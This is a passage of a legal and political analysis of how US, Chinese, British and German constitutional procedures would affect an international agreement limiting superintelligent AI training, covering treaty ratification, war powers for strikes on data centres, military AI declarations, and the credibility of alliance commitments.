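The bill would supply much of the domestic law that a treaty needs before the treaty existed, but it is weaker on the treaty itself. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would make it American policy to "pursue international agreements", and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes this as a direction to the government. The CLOUD Act permits the government to conclude data-sharing agreements, but a direction to pursue an agreement does not clearly give permission to conclude one. The direction may also be unenforceable, because the Supreme Court treats the power to negotiate treaties as the President's alone. When the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear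 how much support the bill would get. It had not become law by early December.

American states have passed their own AI laws, but the Constitution forbids them to make treaties. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, and not only the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

### Promises short of a treaty

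US presidents who expect to lose in Congress often choose an agreement that is not legally binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway write in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that the Senate's treaty process has been "dying a slow death for decades", and that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow executive agreements as well. Some of the most consequential American commitments of recent years have been non-binding, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018 without asking Congress.

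Experts can also try to clarify existing law. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers that has issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatures. The group plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements can influence governments and courts, but they cannot create a limit on AI training where none exists.

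The American and Chinese leaders could set a limit immediately by issuing a joint declaration. But the declaration would give neither government new power over its companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that a non-binding instrument leaves existing legal authorities unchanged. The limit would therefore be close to voluntary for American companies.

### China: who decides before the vote

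China's constitution gives the decision on important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. A ministry negotiates the treaty, usually together with the Foreign Ministry, and sends the text to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews it and passes it to the Standing Committee. If the committee approves, the head of state ratifies the treaty. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires this route for political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and treaties whose terms call for ratification. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself, and ministries can conclude some in their own names.

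In China, the Communist Party decides whether to join a treaty before the formal process begins. The 2023 Foreign Relations Law places foreign policy under the Party's central leadership, and a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping sets its direction. Zhao Leji, who became chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee in 2023, also sits on the small Party committee that runs the country. The legislature does not always approve proposals immediately. In April 1999 an amendment to the highway law fell one vote short, and members passed a version six months later. But that dispute was about fuel taxes, and a public defeat for a treaty the leadership wanted would be far more surprising.

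In the United States, a constitutional-process clause leaves a real chance that Congress will refuse, but in China it returns the decision to roughly the same people who made the promise. The clause still has some use for the other parties, who can demand a formal, public act, such as a State Council regulation, and check whether it exists. They can also treat delay as the leadership's choice, since Beijing could not plausibly blame an obstructive legislature.

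China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the government later submitted it for approval, but by 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress had still not approved it. The most likely explanation is that China's leaders did not want to be bound before the United States was. China's Foreign Relations Law also provides that carrying out a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests. China could not use this provision to justify breaching a treaty, however, under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

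### Britain: twenty-one days and an Act

In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made the government's customary duty to show treaties to Parliament a legal one. A minister must lay the treaty before Parliament and wait 21 days on which both Houses sit. This usually takes five or six weeks, although a treaty laid in July may have to wait until October. If neither House votes against the treaty, the government may ratify it, even if Parliament has held no debate or vote.

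If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can give reasons for going ahead, which starts a new waiting period. The Commons can repeat the vote indefinitely. A vote against ratification in the House of Lords only obliges the minister to explain why the government should still go ahead. In January 2024 the Lords resolved that the government should not yet ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later. Unless either House has already voted against the treaty, a minister can skip the waiting period in exceptional cases, which could matter for an AI agreement reached in a crisis.

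Parliament's stronger power is over legislation, because British courts do not apply a treaty as domestic law until an Act gives it effect. Ministers could restrict chip exports by order under the Export Control Act 2002. They would probably need a new Act to stop a company in London from training a model, or to punish it afterwards, and MPs can amend or defeat a bill in ways that the 21-day rule does not allow. British governments normally get the necessary legislation passed before they ratify, so that the country does not breach the treaty as soon as it joins.

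The three countries' records on chemical weapons show how much this order matters.

| Country | Legislative approval of the treaty | Ratification | First main rules for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No vote required | May 1996 | Act of Parliament, April 1996 |
| China | Standing Committee, December 1996 | April 1997 | State Council regulations, December 1995 |
| United States | Senate, April 1997 | April 1997 | Act of Congress, October 1998 |

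Unlike the United States, Britain and China had rules for companies before they were bound. The drafters of an AI treaty could require each government to show, when it deposits its ratification, that its implementing law is in force. The treaty would take effect later, but no party could spend its first eighteen months without the power to stop a training run.

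## Who decides on the use of force and on military AI?

An implementing law lets a government stop a training run on its own territory, but not in a country that ignores the agreement. MIRI's draft permits parties to use force against a data centre in such a country. Most agreements do not restrict how governments use AI in their own armed forces. States closely guard their national control over the use of force and military AI, but that control may rest with a president, a parliament or a party leadership.

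### What Congress tried to reserve

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973 to limit what a President could do as commander-in-chief without its approval. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. After 60 days, or 90 if the troops need longer to leave safely, the operation must end unless Congress has authorised it.

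Under Section 8(a)(2) of the War Powers Resolution, authority to enter hostilities "shall not be inferred" from any treaty, past or future, unless Congress passes a law that specifically authorises the use of force and states that this is its purpose. Those who think a defence treaty can itself authorise the President to fight could reply that a statute cannot remove a power that comes from the Constitution. No court has settled the point.

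If 67 senators approved an AI agreement that permits strikes on forbidden data centres, their vote would not authorise any strikes, because section 8(a)(2) of the War Powers Resolution requires legislation that specifically does so. Congress could give that authority in the implementing law, as it planned to do for UN forces in 1945, and could limit it to certain targets or a certain number of years.

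### How presidents have acted anyway

Presidents of both parties have found ways around the 1973 law. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, although the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a resolution to authorise the campaign. His lawyers argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it, even though section 8(a) also restricts that inference. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations in Libya past the deadline. His administration argued that the operations were not "hostilities", because American forces faced little danger and were not exchanging sustained fire with the enemy.

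Under the Justice Department's test for such cases, a President may use force without Congress if it serves an important national interest and if the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. The department applied this test to the April 2018 missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites. A strike on one data centre would probably pass it.

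The war with Iran has shown how little Congress can do even in a much larger conflict. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 7 April. When the 60-day deadline arrived, President Trump told Congress that it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to join the House in directing Trump to end military action. This was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the 1973 law, Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*.

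The vote changed little because Congress used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such a measure has no legal effect unless the President has had the chance to sign or veto it, and the White House dismissed the resolution on that ground. A joint resolution does go to the President, but Trump vetoed one on the war in Yemen in 2019 (DeCamp, 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*).

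Fighting resumed on 7 July. Trump's formal notice to Congress opened a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). Senators of both parties questioned whether restarting the period was a way around Congress (IANS, *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026). Anderson (2026) argues in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* that the Democrats' victory in November still left Congress without a straightforward way to end the conflict.

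A clause that leaves force to American "constitutional processes" may therefore leave it, in practice, to one person who informs Congress afterwards.

### Berlin and London

Germany comes closest to what people imagine when they read such a clause. The government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, to deploy armed forces in any armed operation, and in principle needs it beforehand. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not expressly require this. The Federal Constitutional Court derived the rule in July 1994, in a case about German participation in operations in the Adriatic, over Bosnia and in Somalia.

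Germany's 2005 Parliamentary Participation Act sets out how the Bundestag approves military missions. The government's request must state the mission's area, legal basis, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can revoke its approval later. Minor missions go ahead unless enough members ask for a debate within seven days. When danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must then seek approval without delay.

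The court clarified this exception in 2015, in a case about a military evacuation of civilians from Libya. Because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could vote, the government had to report fully to the Bundestag but did not have to seek a retrospective vote. Even in Germany, a quick operation can begin and end without parliamentary approval if the emergency was real.

In Britain, ministers can order military action under the royal prerogative, the powers they inherited from the monarch. Governments have often given the House of Commons a vote since 2003, but no statute requires one. In August 2013 the Commons rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron complied. In April 2018 Theresa May joined the American and French strikes on Syria while Parliament was in recess. She defended the decision to MPs two days later, arguing that a prior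 debate would have compromised the operation.

### Does a national vote make a strike lawful?

A vote in the Bundestag or Congress settles who may give the order, but it doesn't give the country a right under international law to bomb another state. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is acting in self-defence under Article 51. The Syrian strikes had neither the Council's authorisation nor a convincing claim of self-defence, so most international lawyers considered them unlawful, even though Syria had broken a treaty against chemical weapons.

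An AI agreement cannot create a new exception to the UN Charter's ban on force that would apply against states that never joined the agreement. Under Article 103 of the Charter, UN members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The standard example is the ban on aggression.

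The law on force between parties to a treaty is less clear, because a state can consent to foreign force on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether one government's consent still counts if a later government objects when the intervention begins.

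### Would building ASI justify self-defence?

If Anyone Builds It bases its permission for military strikes on Article 51 of the UN Charter. Its draft treaty treats the development of ASI anywhere as a threat to all parties and concludes that, given its scale and speed, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

The wording of the UN Charter weighs against using force in self-defence to stop a state from training an AI model. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting a state's armaments without that state's consent. In 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it held that Article 51 does not let states use force to protect "perceived security interests"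 beyond the article's strict limits.

Several governments, including the American and British, accept a right to act before an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run with weeks left does not seem to meet that test.

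The drafters' best argument is that imminence does not depend only on how soon an attack will come. In 2017 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, listed other relevant factors, including the likely scale of the attack and whether there would be another opportunity to prevent it. If ASI could kill everyone and nobody could stop it once it existed, the last chance to act might come before training finished. The International Court of Justice also left room for extreme cases in 1996, when it declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake.

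These points loosen the timing requirement, but they still assume that somebody is going to attack. A government that builds ASI believing it is safe does not intend to attack anyone, and a loss of control would be an accident, however terrible. The argument is much stronger against a government that plans to use a nearly finished system to disarm or conquer its rivals.

The closest precedent is also unfavourable. In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would have used it to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 drew far less protest. State practice can change the law over time, but other governments' silence is weak evidence that they accept a new right.

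Under current law, building ASI would not by itself justify force in self-defence. A state could not plead necessity either, because the International Law Commission's articles exclude that defence for breaches of peremptory norms. Parties could ask the Security Council to declare a project a threat to peace and authorise force. The Council can do this without an armed attack having occurred, but any permanent member could veto it.

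Governments that the drafters don't have in mind could also invoke a wider right of self-defence. If advanced AI development justified a strike, China could claim a right to bomb a data centre in Texas, and the United States could claim a right to bomb one in Inner Mongolia, each based on its own reading of the evidence.

### One data centre, three capitals

A hypothetical case shows how national procedures would work. The United States, Germany and China are parties to an AI agreement that allows but does not require each party to destroy a prohibited data centre or disable it with a cyber operation. A state outside the agreement is training a model far above the agreement's limit at a single site. Sanctions have failed, and inspectors expect the training run to finish in five weeks.

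The US President could probably order an air strike under the Justice Department's test and report it to Congress within 48 hours. The 60-day limit would matter only if the target retaliated and the fighting continued. A cyber operation would involve Congress even less. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of a sensitive military cyber operation, but can do so up to 48 hours afterwards. If the Central Intelligence Agency carried out the sabotage as a covert action, the President would have to approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees, and in extraordinary circumstances could limit that notice to eight congressional leaders. None of these steps requires a vote in Congress, and on Obama's reading of "hostilities", sabotage by computer from a base in Maryland might not fall under the War Powers Resolution at all.

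The German government would have to find a constitutional basis for using force before asking the Bundestag for a vote. The Basic Law allows the use of the armed forces only for defence or where it expressly permits another use. In 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court found such permission for missions within a "system of mutual collective security", such as the UN or NATO, and the government would have to show that an AI agreement also qualified. The Basic Law also prohibits acts intended to disturb peaceful relations between nations, so doubts about Article 51 of the UN Charter would become part of the domestic debate. With five weeks to act, the government could hardly claim that an emergency justified bypassing the Bundestag.

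A German cyber operation might not need a Bundestag vote. The 2005 law covers soldiers in "armed" operations, and lawyers have not settled whether that includes soldiers in Germany who disable a cooling system abroad. In 2015 German military hackers reportedly entered an Afghan mobile network without a Bundestag mandate to help find a kidnapped aid worker. The case for a vote is stronger when an operation destroys equipment than when it copies location data.

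China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace. When the Congress is not in session, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war after an armed attack on the country or to fulfil a treaty of common defence against aggression. A limited strike would probably involve neither body, since China fought Vietnam in 1979 without declaring war. The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the armed forces. Other parties to the agreement could see whether China had carried out a strike but would have little way of checking which institution had approved it.

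The form of the attack also matters under international law. A cyber operation that physically destroys chips probably counts as a use of force, as bombing them would, but one that only interrupts the training run may not. If the target state had joined the agreement and breached it, the interruption might be a lawful countermeasure, which is a non-forcible act that would normally be illegal but is allowed in response to another state's breach. That defence would not be available here, because the target never joined.

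Secrecy and parliamentary approval conflict most sharply in Germany. If the government published a request for a mandate, the target would learn what was coming and roughly when, and its engineers could copy the half-trained model to another site in the meantime. A public debate would also make it harder to claim that there was, in Webster's words, "no moment for deliberation."

The Bundestag could reduce the problem by approving a general mandate in advance that names a region and a limit on forces but keeps the targets secret, though it would then have no say over any particular strike. A small committee could meet in private instead, but its members could not explain their decision to voters or object in public. Even approval afterwards is difficult for a cyber operation that works only while the victim thinks its equipment has failed on its own. The draft from If Anyone Builds It partly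 allows for this by letting the required public statement wait until "security permits", but the attacking government would decide when that was.

### What states have accepted on military AI

The existing law of war applies to weapons that use AI, but no treaty deals specifically with them. So far, governments have mainly made political promises about them.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly sixty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The November revision dropped the February text's call for human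 control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, has lost the support of the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul, though the United States did. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

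The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, were supposed to produce something firmer. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its conferences decide by consensus, so any party can block a result. Before the review conference of November 2026, seven states, none of them a great power, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

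*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the text still instructed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding.

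The American position, like a constitutional-process clause, leaves action to each state, but without a treaty obligation. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war. Even a binding protocol would leave each state free not to ratify. The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban.

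### Two understandings between Trump and Xi

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed, through parallel announcements, on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), alongside the Chinese statement. The texts match closely, except that the American one has "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one has "AI".

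The announcements of a U.S.-China AI safety channel create no duty to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they leave unclear which incidents are serious enough to use it for and what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

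The November understanding goes further in substance but is even less formal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and attacked a lorry by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version requires the human to understand the decision or have time to reverse it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes.

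| Commitment | Legal form | Who can end or block it | What a legislature approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Non-binding declaration | Any endorsing government can abandon it | Nothing |
| A Coruña summit (February 2026) | Non-binding declaration | Any endorsing government can abandon it | Nothing |
| Trump–Xi dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Parallel government announcements | Either government | Nothing |
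| UN talks on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Mandate to draft a text, which may or may not be binding | Any of the 128 parties can block a result | In many states the parent convention, but not the mandate |
| Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement (November 2026) | Spoken understanding, known from Bessent's account | Either leader | Nothing |

### Should defence be left to each state?

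Governments have serious reasons to keep military AI out of international agreements. An inspector who examined a targeting system closely enough to confirm that it met a rule would also learn how to defeat it. Much of the system is software, which its owner can change soon after the inspection, so a limit might restrain only states that intend to comply. States must already follow the law of war, and many review new weapons for compliance with it. Exempting military AI can also bring in countries that would otherwise stay out, which may be why the Council of Europe's convention unconditionally excludes defence.

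The objection to a military exemption is that it removes some of the most dangerous uses from the agreement, including target selection, offensive cyber operations and support for nuclear command. The people most likely to die from a faulty weapon live in another country and cannot vote for the legislature that is supposed to control it. A government could also evade a training threshold that did not apply to defence ministries by moving its largest training runs into a military programme, where fewer outsiders would see them.

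National control can also be weaker than it sounds, because it often means control by a defence ministry. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it without Congress. Congress has gone a little further on nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, it declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a President's decision to use them.

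A treaty can leave lawmaking to national procedure without exempting the armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention has each state adopt implementing measures through its own constitutional process, but it also required armies to declare and destroy their stockpiles, which the United States finished doing in 2023. An AI agreement could apply its training threshold to military data centres and leave the use of finished systems to each state. Inspectors would need to measure how much computation a site performed, but they would not need to read its targeting code. Defence ministries would still resist, because an enemy would want to know how many chips a secret site has and how heavily they are used.

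## Does leaving the decision to each state weaken the promise?

When a government reserves the right to decide for itself on sanctions and force, others have to guess what it will do. This affects the agreement's credibility, meaning how far others expect a state to carry out its promises or threats. A government tempted to train a forbidden AI model will give less weight to a penalty it doubts will be imposed. Greece worried in 1923 that the League of Nations had the same problem.

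### Giving up the choice

The American economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for automatic promises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat that would be painful to carry out is hard to believe, because once the other side has acted, doing nothing often hurts less. Schelling's remedy was to give up the option of doing nothing. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows that it will fight. In a passage that Benson quotes in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), Schelling describes deterrence as "rigging the trip-wire" and waiting. American troops in West Berlin were a trip-wire during the Cold War. They could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have left a President little choice about responding.

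Like burning a bridge behind an army, an automatic trigger makes it harder to back out, but a government can still break the treaty if it accepts the consequences. Under a constitutional-process clause, it may be able to stay out without facing the full consequences.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, describes two ways a state can show that it is serious. It can sink costs by spending money now that it won't get back, for example on moving troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to act, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

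Invented figures can illustrate how tying hands works. Suppose a government would lose 8 in trade and gain 5 in security from an embargo. With no promise to keep, it stays out, because acting would leave it 3 worse off. If it would lose 4 in votes and reputation by breaking a promise, it imposes the embargo, because losing 3 is better than losing 4. Now suppose the treaty lets it decline lawfully. Its critics can no longer say that it broke its word, so it might lose only 1 by staying out, and it stays out again. A rival that can work this out has little reason to fear an embargo.

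On this reasoning, a rival should take a partial promise as a sign that the state will probably do nothing. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) takes up Fearon's puzzle of why partial promises are nevertheless so common. Excluding pure non-aggression pacts, states formed 536 alliances between 1815 and 2003, and 171 of these oblige the members only to consult. Britain and France had an agreement of this kind from 1912, which left each free to stay out of a war, while their military staffs planned to fight together. Britain did fight in 1914, which was more than the agreement required, but the agreement had failed to deter Germany, whose leaders hoped until the last days that Britain would stay neutral.

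Schelling's work on threats that leave "something to chance" offers a partial defence of uncertain promises. Under such a threat, an opponent backs away from a step because it carries some risk of disaster. A parliamentary vote that the prime minister can't control creates a similar risk. The defence is only partial because a small chance of an export ban is much less frightening than a small chance of nuclear war.

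### What a legislature can add

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more credible. A leader who bypasses the legislature can sign quickly, but other governments learn little about whether the country will carry out the deal, and legislators may later refuse the money or laws it needs. If legislators take part from the start, their objections come out before the other side relies on the promise. Kenzer (2014), in *Ratification and Reliability*, summarises a later article in which Martin treats the American treaty procedure as a signal. A President who goes through with it shows that the commitment is serious, because the procedure is slow and politically difficult. During the SALT II talks on nuclear arms, the Soviet foreign minister insisted on ratification so that the agreement would not have an "inferior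 status", though the Senate never voted on it. Kenzer's own test, in an undergraduate thesis, found that ratified alliances are more reliable but could not establish why.

Martin's argument mostly concerns approval before a state commits itself, and legislators may have changed their minds or lost their seats by the time of a later vote. But the two kinds of approval affect each other. American senators accepted the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 partly because it protected Congress's later role, so the United States might not have made the promise at all without the clause leaving action to each state's constitutional process.

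A legislature can also authorise action before it is needed. In January 1955 Congress authorised President Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan, by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate. The American defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate approved the following month, committed the United States to act through its "constitutional processes". China could see from the January vote that one of those processes was already complete. Schelling observed that a negotiator is stronger if legislation has fixed the country's position in advance. A parliament that passed an AI sanctions law before anyone broke the limit would strengthen its government's threat in the same way.

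Leaving the decision to each state may also make governments' promises more honest. Rosendorff and Milner, whose work Chiba and colleagues cite, argue that governments unsure of their future interests write escape clauses so that they can set aside their obligations without punishment. A government that expects parliament to resist might refuse to join a treaty that requires an automatic embargo, or sign it and hope it never has to impose one. Under looser terms, it can join and promise only what it intends to do. Whether this helps depends on how many more states join under the looser terms and how likely those states are to act.

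### An invented example

Suppose a state would gain 40 from breaking a limit on AI training, and each treaty member that responds would inflict a loss of 10 on it. The average penalty is 10 times the number of members, multiplied by the probability that each one responds.

An automatic treaty has four members. Each responds with a probability of 0.9, because governments sometimes break even firm promises, so the average penalty is 4 × 0.9 × 10 = 36. That is less than the gain of 40, so a violator who cares only about averages goes ahead. A treaty with reserved decisions has ten members, each of which responds with a probability of 0.6. Its average penalty is 10 × 0.6 × 10 = 60, which is enough to deter the violator. The penalty exceeds the gain as long as the probability is above 0.4.

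The looser treaty does better in this example because it has six more members. With six members in total, its average penalty would be 36, the same as the automatic treaty's. With seven it would be 42, which is just enough. The automatic treaty could never impose more than 40 with four members, however reliable they were, but a fifth member would raise its average to 45. Anyone who argues for reserved decisions therefore has to show that such decisions bring in more countries.

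So far, each of the ten legislatures has decided independently. If nine of them instead copy the tenth, there is a 0.6 probability that all ten countries respond and a 0.4 probability that none does.

| Treaty | Average penalty | Chance of no penalty | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, four members | 36 | 0.01% | 40 |
| Reserved, ten independent legislatures | 60 | 0.01% | 100 |
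| Reserved, ten legislatures that follow one | 60 | 40% | 100 |

The average penalty is still 60, but the violator now has a 40% chance of facing no penalty. When the legislatures decide independently, the chance that the penalty is less than the gain of 40 is only about 5%. A violator willing to take risks might accept the new odds. A patient one can do better by watching the leading legislature and starting the training run when an election or a budget dispute has made a vote for sanctions unlikely, since the average of 60 gives no protection then.

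Legislatures could easily copy each other. European parliaments might wait to see what Congress does, and exporters in every country would argue against moving first. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, argue that states with unreliable partners spread the risk of abandonment over more alliances, and that these visible alliances should also help deter rivals. The table suggests a limit to that strategy, because extra allies add little safety if they all back out together.

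### Promises that are too firm

A very credible promise can also cause trouble, because an ally that is certain of help may refuse a reasonable compromise or start a fight. Its partners may then have to join a conflict they never wanted. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this danger entrapment and contrasted it with the opposite danger, abandonment. Chiba and colleagues point out that a state can always refuse to join a war, so an ally can entrap it only if breaking the promise would have serious consequences for that state. The consequences that make a promise credible therefore also create the risk of entrapment.

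Benson's figures are consistent with this. In data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2000, he found that members of alliances that promised support in any war, such as the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy, were more likely to start a military dispute. The predicted probability for a pair of states in a given year rose from 0.63% to 2.2%. States planning a war may seek out such alliances, so the promise may not have caused the aggression.

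Less reliable alliances may have a benefit once a dispute has begun. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford (2023) studied military disputes that states started against members of defensive alliances. They used recent shifts in military strength as a sign of how reliable the challenger thought the alliance was. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate.

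Alliances seem to drag the United States into conflicts only rarely. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley found only five cases since 1945 in which they might have done so, including Vietnam and Kosovo, and he doubted even those. According to Beckley, the United States uses loopholes in its treaties, sidesteps dangerous commitments and plays allies' demands off against each other. That is less reassuring for a small country that relies on one of those treaties than for American voters. An article in War on the Rocks that presents the same argument recommends keeping the allies while strengthening Congress's control over when a President can send forces into battle.

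Drafters can guard against a reckless member without weakening the promise for everyone. When the United States signed its treaty with Taiwan in December 1954, it feared that Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, would attack the Chinese mainland and expect American help. In notes exchanged alongside the treaty, the two governments agreed that Taiwan would use force from its territory only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. An AI treaty could similarly deny automatic support to a member that had provoked the dispute or made an accusation it knew to be false.

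### How often allies keep their word

Researchers measure alliance reliability by listing wars, finding the alliances whose terms each war triggered, and checking whether the allies did as they had promised. Their results have varied widely. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, reports that two studies from the 1980s found rates of 27% and 23% because they asked only whether a country joined its ally's war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, first read the treaties to see what each ally had promised, for the period from 1816 to 1944. They found a rate of 74.5% after counting allies that had promised neutrality and stayed neutral as reliable, and excluding allies whose promises didn't cover the war.

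Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, updated the data and extended them to 2003. They found that allies honoured their commitments 50% of the time overall, 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. Allies honoured defence pacts less often than average, at 41% for the whole period. By Storm's figures, they did so in 6 of 43 tests after 1945.

In those data, the United States broke its defence commitments every time they were tested after 1945. Storm, who examined the cases at Norway's defence research institute, identified five. Two are from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when the United States had commitments to both sides and could hardly have fought for both. Another is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held near the mainland. The United States sent aircraft carriers and escorted Taiwan's supply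 ships, and Taiwan kept the islands. The data count this as a broken promise because the United States did not enter the fighting. But the treaty required it only to "act to meet the common danger" by its constitutional processes, and sending a fleet seems a reasonable way to do that.

The sample also leaves out the allies' response in September 2001, because the attackers were not a state. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) applies several alternative coding rules to updated data and estimates that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that wars tested over two centuries. Reliability was again lower after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that drop. The 22% figure is therefore weak evidence that modern, loosely worded treaties are worthless.

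### States choose the promises they can keep

Even a perfect count of kept promises would not show the effect of a treaty's wording. Suppose there are 100 alliances with firm promises and 100 with loose ones. Rivals attack members of ten firm alliances, and the allies help in five cases. Rivals attack members of 40 loose alliances, and the allies help in 30. A researcher who looked only at wars would find that states kept 50% of firm promises and 75% of loose ones, but would miss that the firm promises had prevented far more attacks.

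Data on whether allies keep their promises leave out alliances that deterred every attacker, because those alliances were never tested. Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, compared with 53% in the earlier period.

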